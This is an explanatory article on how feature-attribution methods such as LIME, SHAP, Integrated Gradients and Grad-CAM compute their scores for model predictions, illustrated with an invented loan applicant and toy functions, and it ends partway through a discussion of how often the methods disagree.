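# How post-hoc feature-attribution explanations shape what users learn about model predictions

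## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and what could a reader learn from it?

A feature-attribution explanation is a list of scores that divides one output of a predictive model among the model's inputs. A model is a rule, usually learned from past data, that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number or category, called a prediction. Lenders, hospitals and schools use models with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow the arithmetic by eye. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make such systems understandable, have built methods that summarise a prediction after the model has made it. The best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. Their scores are often shown in a bar chart that looks easy to read but supports fewer conclusions than it seems to.

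### A refused application

Dana, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a higher credit limit. A model turns five facts about her into a score, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 50. Dana gets 31, so the bank refuses, and it sends her a chart headed "What affected your score":

```
Average score of all applicants: 58

Feature                     Dana    Lowered score | Raised score
On-time payment rate         82%   ############## |             -14
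Credit used                  90%      ########### |             -11
Months since late payment      3           ###### |              -6
Age                           24              ### |              -3
Number of past loans           6                  | #######      +7

Dana's score: 31    Needed for approval: 50
```

The score, the pass mark and the heading come from a six-feature scenario in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026); the five features and the other numbers here are illustrative. The bars add up to −27, which takes the average score of 58 down to Dana's 31. Software often draws the bars end to end, starting at the average prediction and finishing at Dana's, in what *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes as a waterfall plot.

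The chart is a local explanation, meaning it covers one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's bar across all applicants. A feature can matter a lot on average but hardly at all for Dana.

Some details that look cosmetic change what a reader sees. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) contains two SHAP charts of the same declined credit application. In the chart for "bad credit", the bars raise the output from an average of 0.3 to 0.68, and in the chart for "good credit", they lower it from 0.7 to 0.32. Both are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other gets every sign backwards. *CoAX* (2026) separates signed attributions from a simpler display, feature importance, which keeps only the scores that support the prediction. If the prediction is "refuse", Dana's past loans disappear from that display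 because they count against refusal. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), a loan applicant named Ann sees a high score for her age when the software treats age as a number, but grouping ages into ranges can shrink that score.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Suppose Dana's bank uses this formula, in which the subtracted numbers are the averages over all applicants:

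score = 58 + 1 × (on-time rate − 96) − 0.2 × (credit used − 35) + 0.25 × (months since late payment − 27) + 0.2 × (age − 39) + 3.5 × (past loans − 4)

Anyone can read this model directly. Dana's payment rate is 14 percentage points below average, and each percentage point counts for one point, so the bar is −14. The other four bars are calculated the same way.

Even a linear model allows more than one attribution for the same prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes the coefficient as a natural global attribution and the coefficient times the input as a natural local one. Multiplying the coefficient by Dana's raw payment rate gives that feature a score of +82, while multiplying it by her distance from the average gives −14. The scores differ because they use different baselines, where a baseline is the reference input against which a method measures contributions.

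Other readable models, called generalized additive models, give each feature a curve instead of a single coefficient and add up the results. A neural network has no coefficients or curves that can be read this way. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that a large weight inside a three-layer network might raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network. People who want to explain such a model's predictions usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training without changing the model. Dana's chart could have come from the formula above or from a network, and a reader couldn't tell which from the chart alone.

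### Counterfactual explanations

The bank could instead have written to Dana, "If your on-time payment rate had been 95% and you had used 60% of your credit, we would have approved your application." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Under the formula, the better payment rate adds 13 points and the lower credit use adds 6, raising Dana's score from 31 to 50.

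*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) requires that changing all the inputs listed in such an explanation changes the decision, and that changing only some of them does not. Dana's sentence meets both requirements. Changing only her payment rate would bring her to 44, and changing only her credit use would bring her to 37, neither of which would change the decision.

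They object that a list of weights leaves this question open. An applicant told that income and loan amount mattered most in a refusal still cannot tell whether changing either one would be enough, whether both must change, or whether even changing both would fall short. Dana's two longest bars are payment rate and credit use, yet under the formula a perfect payment record alone would leave her at 49, short of approval, and so would using none of her credit. A short bar can be decisive for someone else. An applicant with a score of 48 and the same −3 for age would have been approved if they were of average age.

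This is because the bars account for the score, while the decision also depends on the pass mark. If the bank had set its pass mark at 30, it would have approved Dana and shown her the same five bars. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that real systems often combine a prediction with costs and benefits. For example, a lender may accept a fairly risky borrower at a high enough interest rate, and an explanation of the risk estimate does not explain that decision.

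Counterfactuals do not rank the features behind the current score, and a prediction usually has several counterfactuals. Under the formula, Dana would also have got through with twelve past loans instead of six. Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) describes a rejected applicant who would have succeeded by being 30 instead of 20, earning $2,200 instead of $1,500, being female instead of male, and living in California instead of New York.

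### What the model used

Of the things Dana might want to learn from her chart, it comes closest to showing what the model used for this prediction. She can see from it that, compared with an average applicant, her payment record lowered her score the most and her past loans raised it.

A missing bar is easy to misread, though. An applicant whose on-time rate is exactly 96% gets a zero for that feature, even though the formula gives a full point for each percentage point. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists among the common errors taking a zero to mean that the feature is irrelevant, or that the model is fair when the feature is a protected characteristic such as sex.

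They also have a more basic objection. They see an explanation as a statistic, like a median, that reduces a complicated function to a few numbers and is useful only if it clearly relates to some ordinary question. Counterfactuals meet this standard because they answer "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" Attributions are supposed to answer "which features are important?", but the various methods give very different lists, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, are more forgiving and hold that these methods do nothing wrong, since each describes a particular formal aspect of the model. The two positions are close, because each score has an exact mathematical meaning that the word "important" on a chart does not convey.

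### How the model would respond to a change

Dana's +7 for past loans compares her present number of loans with a reference value. It doesn't show how her score would change if she took out another. Under the formula, another loan would raise her score. But a second model, in which the contribution of past loans rises until the sixth and then drops steeply, could produce the same five bars for Dana, and under that model an eighth loan would lower her score. Readers can work out the effect of another loan from the bar only if they already know that the model is linear.

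Xuan and colleagues describe which questions each kind of explanation can answer. Besides attributions and counterfactuals, they include the individual conditional expectation curve, which shows how one applicant's score changes as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed.

| Question about Dana | Attribution chart | Counterfactual | One-feature curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected this score most? | Yes | No | No |
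| Did her current value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower it? | No | No | Yes |
| What could she change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last "yes" for the curve is reliable when one feature is enough, but it may not be in a model with interactions, where the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. None of the three supports conclusions about other applicants.

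### What causes the outcome in the world

Although the bank's model predicts how borrowers will behave, its chart shouldn't be read as a list of reasons why people fail to repay. In the twelve-loan counterfactual, Dana takes out six more loans and her score under the formula rises, but it would be strange to think that the extra loans made her a more reliable payer.

Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, and gets a line with a slope of 0.77. This suggests that the two grades are associated, but not that extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's mathematics. They distinguish auditing a model, which studies the model itself, from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world. They argue that without further assumptions, this kind of inference reveals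 only associations.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that causes inside the system are much easier to establish, because anyone with access can change an input, run the model again and look at the result. Reading the bars in an attribution chart does not replace that experiment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that one more unit of the feature would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

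### Whether to trust the prediction

The bars still add up when the model is wrong. The model mistakenly rejects Ann, the applicant whose age score depended on the encoding, and both of her charts are consistent with that rejection.

So a reader has to use outside knowledge to infer trustworthiness. A loan officer who sees a long bar for a feature that should be irrelevant has reason to be suspicious. A chart full of sensible features is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can weigh sensible features badly. The model's error rate on applicants like Dana would be more informative, but the chart doesn't show it. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust.

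Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. The two can differ. They say explanations should provide grounds for deciding whether to trust a model. If designers tune a method until its output looks right to people, it may produce trust without providing those grounds.

### Who is reading

Official definitions of explainability assume different readers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) finds no agreed definition in finance. US regulators ask how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is an engineer's question, whereas the OECD's principles concern whether the people affected can understand how the system reached an outcome. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning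 (ML) models* (2025) covers ten kinds of stakeholder, though four are enough for most purposes.

- **The developer** wants to find faults and fix them. One chart is a clue, which the developer can follow up by rerunning the model, looking at other cases or retraining.
- **The professional who decides**, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to judge whether to follow this prediction. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor who needs an overview of a risk model when starting to use it, and later the reasoning about a particular patient.
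- **The person affected** wants to know why the answer was no, and then either to get a different answer next time or to contest this one.
- **The auditor** checks the model against a law or a standard and needs evidence about many cases. For fairness, Bordt and colleagues recommend using the measures that already exist for it instead of trying to read it off attributions.

These needs conflict, sometimes within one person. Freiesleben and König use age as an example. If Dana wants advice, her explanation should leave out age because she cannot change it, but if she suspects discrimination, age is the feature she most needs to see. The needs of different readers conflict partly over how much detail to include. Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, calls for more comprehensive technical information for auditors and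 supervisors than for policyholders. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality regulators require may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

All four readers also depend on the quality of the explanation itself, which researchers describe with three terms. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone runs the method again or alters the input slightly. A program that printed Dana's five bars for every applicant would be perfectly stable but almost never faithful. Disagreement means that two explanations of the same prediction differ in their top features, or in the order or signs of those features.

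## How do the common methods compute their scores, and why do the scores differ?

Two attribution methods can score the same prediction differently without either making a mistake. A model that multiplies two numbers is enough to show it. Let f = x1 × x2, and take the input x1 = 2, x2 = 3, so that the output is 6. Three standard calculations give three different rankings:

| Calculation | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Ranked first |
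|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | x1 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | x2 |

The common methods all measure how the output responds to changes in the input. They differ in which inputs they change, by how much, and what they put in place of the original values.

### Gradients

The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the product, the rate for x1 equals the value of x2, which is 3, and the rate for x2 equals the value of x1, which is 2. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 adds 0.03 to the output, and raising x2 by the same amount adds 0.02.

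In a neural network, one backward pass through the layers produces the rates of change for every input, so few attribution methods need less computation than this method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, heat maps showing the parts of an image that matter for a given class.

Gradients are flawed measures of contribution because they depend on the inputs' units. If someone recorded x1 in tenths, its gradient would drop from 3 to 0.3 and the ranking would flip. Multiplying each gradient by its input removes this dependence, but the resulting scores, (6, 6), add up to twice the output.

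The other weakness appears where a function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit, even though setting it to 0 would lower the output to 0.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes an input altogether and measures the drop. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a picture while monitoring the classifier's output, to find out whether the network was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. In general:

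```
score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by a reference value)
```

If the reference value is 0, replacing either number in the product with it lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the scores are (6, 6). If the reference value is 1, the scores are (3, 4).

When an effect needs two features together, occlusion gives each one full credit, so their scores add up to more than the effect itself. It gives too little credit to features that duplicate each other. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero.

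### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many different combinations of features and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Perturb it, by making many copies with random parts switched off.
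3. Query the original model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, allowing only a few features. Its coefficients are the scores.

For the product there are only four possible copies. Suppose that switching a number off means replacing it with 0, that D² is the number of features switched off, and that σ is 1:

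| x1 | x2 | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 6 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 | 0.37 |
| on | off | 0 | 0.37 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.14 |

The best-fitting linear model gives each feature a coefficient of about 4.4. With a very large bandwidth, all four copies have equal weight and each coefficient is 3. Smaller bandwidths move both coefficients towards 6. The scores also need not account for the prediction. With equal weights, the linear model predicts 4.5 for the original input, but the true output is 6.

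With numerical data, a LIME-style method can add random noise to the inputs instead of switching them off. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of this and shows that its coefficients approach the gradient as the noise shrinks. For the product, independent noise centred on 2 and 3 gives coefficients of (3, 2) on average, however wide the noise is. The choice of perturbation alone therefore determines whether a LIME-style explanation scores the two inputs equally or ranks x1 first.

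The bandwidth σ also affects explanations on real data. Gaudel and colleagues point out that the tabular version of LIME sets σ to 0.75 without explaining why. For one prediction by a model trained on a wine dataset, raising σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero. Locality is LIME's main appeal, but the most local of these settings gave no information about the features, because nearly all the weight was on the unaltered input and the linear model had almost nothing to learn from.

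Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no pattern of missing patches can represent the tint. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, a faithful linear summary may not exist. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user.

LIME can still expose a bad model. "Why Should I Trust You?" used it to explain a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

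### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In a model, the features are the players. The calculation starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

This requires a value function, the rule that says what the model outputs when only some features are known. The simplest rule fills in unknown features from a baseline:

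| Known features | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Output, baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| x1 only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| x2 only | 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), whichever number comes second adds the whole 6, so each averages 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages 2. x2 adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages 3.

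The general formula, for n features and a value function v, is:

```
score of i = sum over every set S of features that excludes i:
             |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
```

The term in brackets is what feature i adds once the features in S are known, and the fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The scores are additive, meaning they sum to the difference between the output with every feature known and the output with no features known. Here that difference is 6 − 0 = 6 for the first baseline and 6 − 1 = 5 for the second. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of that player's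 shares in each.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this result to explainable AI under the name SHAP, and the proof of uniqueness is a large part of its appeal. But the Shapley values are unique only for a given value function, so (3, 3) and (2, 3) can both be Shapley values of the same prediction. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that researchers have used so many different value functions, with such different results, that the uniqueness means little in practice.

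### KernelSHAP and other shortcuts

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of known and unknown features. Dana's five features make 32 combinations, but 20 features make about a million and 30 make over a billion. One shortcut is to sample random orders and average the results. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

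KernelSHAP reuses LIME's machinery. It also creates copies with some features missing, queries the model and fits a weighted linear model, but Lundberg and Lee replaced LIME's weights with these:

```
weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

n = number of features    k = number of known features
C(n, k) = number of ways to choose k features from n
```

They proved that with these weights, and with every combination included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights are very different from LIME's. With 15 features, a copy with 14 known features and a copy with only one each get a weight of 1/15, while a copy with seven gets 1/25,740. LIME would give the copy with one known feature very little weight because it is far from the original.

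The formula gives infinite weight to the copy with no features and the copy with all of them, which in practice forces the linear model to match both outputs exactly. For the product with baseline (1, 1), this fixes the intercept at 1 and the sum of the two coefficients at 5. Fitting the model to the outputs of the remaining copies, 2 and 3, as closely as this constraint allows then gives the coefficients (2, 3).

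KernelSHAP ordinarily evaluates only a sample of the feature combinations, so its scores are estimates. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute exact Shapley values in reasonable time. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP's two value functions give different scores whenever features are correlated.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix the gradient's trouble with flat regions. The method picks a baseline b, moves in a straight line from there to the input, and averages the gradient along the way:

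```
score of i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient for i between b and x
```

On the way from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the gradient for x1 rises steadily from 0 to 3, averaging 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient for x2 averages 1 over a distance of 3, which also gives 3. Starting from (1, 1) instead gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 3. In the one-input function that flattens out, the line crosses the stretch where the function rises, so the feature gets its full credit of 1.

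These scores also add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so developers can check the arithmetic. Software approximates the average with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps from (0, 0), the standard approximation gives 3.15 for each number, for a total of 6.3 instead of 6. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding more if the total is off.

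Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values for the product, but not for every function. Suppose the function instead returns the smaller of the two numbers, so that with the same input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0) the output is 2. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x1 is always the smaller number, so x1 gets all the credit and the scores are (2, 0). The Shapley calculation switches one number at a time from 0 to its final value, and the output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the scores are (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

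Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also differ in practical ways. A Shapley calculation on a 100 × 100 pixel image needs 10,000 calls to the network for each order in which the pixels are added, and it mixes original and baseline pixels into pictures unlike anything in the training data. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients follows a straight line through dimmer versions of the same picture. But it needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees.

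With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for any black pixel, so the blackest parts of a cat will seem not to matter even if the network recognises the cat by its black fur.

Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness proofs. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and they give four new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets within a class of attribution methods. As with Shapley values, someone still has to choose the baseline.

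### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image instead of pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the heat map as follows:

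1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every number in every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

The grid is only 14 × 14 in two of the networks tested, so the map is a blurry patch, but it separates classes well. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers only the cat, whereas some sharper gradient-based maps look almost the same for both animals. The maps also resemble those from occlusion and take a tiny fraction of the computation.

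The averaging step loses information. Suppose a feature map has the values 2 and 3 at two places, and the class score is their product. The gradients are 3 and 2, which average 2.5, so the heat map is 2.5 × (2, 3) = (5, 7.5). The second place looks more important, although the gradient is larger at the first. HiResCAM, one of eight related methods that Sarpong and Commey catalogue, skips the averaging and would give (6, 6). Some of the others use no gradients, and some combine maps from several layers.

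### What stands in for a missing feature

Most of these methods replace a removed feature with another value, and the choice of value changes what the scores mean. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this choice to help the reader. To keep age out of its advice to Dana, the bank could use a baseline that shares her age. The −3 for age would disappear, and the other four bars would stay the same. Those four would add up to −24, the gap between her 31 and the 55 that an otherwise average applicant of her age would score. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to understand the choice.

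*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for using the model's average output as the starting point because a single reference input can be arbitrary. To calculate this average, a method fills in missing features many times with values from real data and averages the model's outputs.

The scores also depend on how the software draws feature values from the data. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, equally often, and a model multiplies them. Its average output on real cases is 0.5. If the software draws each feature separately, it creates mixed cases that never occur, and the average falls to 0.25. For an input of (1, 1), the model outputs 1, so the scores must add up to 0.5 with the first average and 0.75 with the second.

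*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value and also tests them with fraud analysts. The versions differ only in how they represent a missing feature. Some use fixed values, such as zeros or averages. Others draw values uniformly from a range, from the whole dataset, or from cases that resemble the one under review. The rest draw values from cases with a particular model output, so a refused applicant could be compared with approved ones.

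### True to the model or true to the data?

The longest-running argument concerns features that are correlated. Suppose a hospital stores each patient's temperature, in degrees above normal, in two databases. Call the two entries x1 and x2. They are always equal and both average 0. A model outputs x1 and never uses x2. For a patient with x1 = x2 = 1, there are two ways to fill in whatever is missing:

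| Known features | Missing value drawn from all patients | Missing value drawn from patients who match on the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

The two versions differ only when x2 alone is known. The left-hand version, called marginal or interventional, draws x1 from all patients, which gives an average of 0. The right-hand version, called conditional or observational, draws x1 only from patients with x2 = 1, all of whom also have x1 = 1. The versions agree when features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the dispute over which version to use its slogan, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

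The model doesn't use x2, so a score of 0.5 for it looks like an error. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a nearly identical example and argue that the mistake comes from confusing observing a value with setting it. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one should set it and leave the others at their usual distribution, as the marginal version does.

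Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they allowed the software to treat features as independent, which amounts to using marginal averages. Janzing and colleagues argue that the definition itself should have used marginal averages, and that researchers who bring the approximation closer to conditional averages are making it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, and the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model depends on a feature it was forbidden to use.

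**The case for following the data.** To compute the marginal scores, the software has to query the model about an impossible patient, whose temperature is 1 in one database and 0 in the other. A flexible model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and the scores depend on those outputs.

Two other models, one that outputs x2 and one that outputs the average of x1 and x2, make the same predictions as the original model for every real patient. The marginal scores are (1, 0) for the original, (0, 1) for the x2 model and (0.5, 0.5) for the average, while the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) for all three. The marginal scores reflect differences between the models that never affect a real prediction, which are a distraction if the aim is to learn which measurements carry information about patients.

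Conditional scores can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't include. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received a nonzero conditional score because it is correlated with the features in the model, while its marginal score was zero. Conditional scores could similarly expose a lender whose model excludes a protected characteristic but reconstructs it from other data. Chen and colleagues add that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations, can also reveal indirect dependence.

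The conditional version is much harder to compute because the software has to estimate how the missing features behave for every combination of known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage. Estimating this from exact matches alone in the training data fails badly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of a person's values occurs anywhere else in the data, knowing any one feature identifies that person, and all features get equal scores regardless of the model.

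Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment for each. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed applicants' features to the average, one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the effect of moving a feature to its average. But an applicant such as Dana wants to know about that effect, and a nonzero score for a feature the bank's model never uses would lead her to change the wrong thing.

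The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. However, they got similar results by using marginal scores with a different linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, it may therefore be better to change the model than the explanation method.

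*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which fills in missing features according to what would happen if someone changed the known ones in the real world. If a nurse types the same reading into both databases, changing x2 does not affect x1, and the scores are (1, 0). If the first database copies the reading from the second, changing x2 also changes x1, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). This removes the ambiguity only for users who know how the features affect one another, which is a demanding requirement in most applications.

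The marginal version is the better choice for a chart meant to explain a particular model's decision, provided that its impossible cases don't drive the result. Readers can't tell from the label "SHAP values" alone which version produced a chart. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the value function and baseline along with the scores. The table below lists these choices for each method.

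| Method | Holds fixed | Varies | Compares against | Scores for x1 × x2 at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All other inputs | One input, very slightly | The input itself | (3, 2) |
| Occlusion | All other inputs | One input or patch, by removing it | The same input with a reference value there | (6, 6) with 0; (3, 4) with 1 |
| LIME, on/off version | The replacement value and the bandwidth | Random combinations of parts | Altered copies, weighted by closeness | (4.4, 4.4) with 0 and σ = 1 |
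| Shapley, single baseline | Known features | Which features are known, over all orders | The output at the baseline | (3, 3) from (0, 0); (2, 3) from (1, 1) |
| Shapley, marginal | Known features | The same, with missing values drawn from all cases | The average output | Depends on the data |
| Shapley, conditional | Known features | The same, with missing values drawn from matching cases | The average output | Depends on the data |
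| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from the baseline | All inputs together, along that line | The output at the baseline | (3, 3) from (0, 0); (2, 3) from (1, 1) |
| Grad-CAM | The network after its last convolutional layer | The values in that layer's feature maps, very slightly | No reference image | (5, 7.5) for two places in one map |

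## How often do explanation methods disagree, and what can be done about it?

Data scientists who regularly explain models tend to run several methods on the same prediction, and they often find that the results differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. According to the 2024 journal version, 22 of them almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through the companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, so they are heavy users, and the rates may not hold for analysts in general.

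### What counts as a disagreement

Different numbers alone don't count. All but one of the interviewees thought that scores from different methods could not be compared directly, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP reports shares of a total. They compared other things:

- which features are at the top of each list, usually the first five to ten (21 of 25)
- whether each top feature has the same sign (19)
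- whether the top features come in the same order (18)
- which of two particular features ranks higher, such as salary or credit score (16)

One interviewee described a refused loan with two conflicting explanations. In the first, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second, it counted against the refusal. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

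Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two lists, ordered by the size of the scores regardless of sign. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and k is 3:

| Position | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (−) | debt (+) |
| 2 | debt (+) | income (+) |
| 3 | age (−) | tenure (−) |

| Measure | Share of the top k features that | Result |
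|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists | 2/3 (income and debt) |
| Sign agreement | appear in both with the same sign | 1/3 (debt) |
| Rank agreement | appear in both at the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | appear in both at the same position with the same sign | 0 |

The other two measures work on any set of features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists. Rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to +1 for identical ones. For a user who cares only about income and debt, these lists have a pairwise rank agreement of 0 and a rank correlation of −1.

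How severe the disagreement looks depends on the measure. Rank agreement is 0 here even though income and debt have only swapped places. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit for nearby positions, which comes to 4/9.

Some agreement also arises by chance. With seven features and k set to 5, two random rankings share 71% of their top features on average and never less than 60%, though their average rank agreement is only 14%. A feature agreement of 70% is therefore no better than chance on a dataset with seven features, but it would be far above chance on one with a hundred.

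### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, the gradient times the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They explained six models on four datasets. Two datasets were tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and the other of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. The others were a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the result, so random error explains little of what they found.

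With a neural network on the defendants' data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input, but the first two consistently disagreed with the last two. Disagreement was at least about as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

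The methods disagreed more on text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. The gradient and the gradient times the input did have 61% of their top 11 words in common, compared with about 25% expected by chance, since 11 words were about a quarter of a typical sentence.

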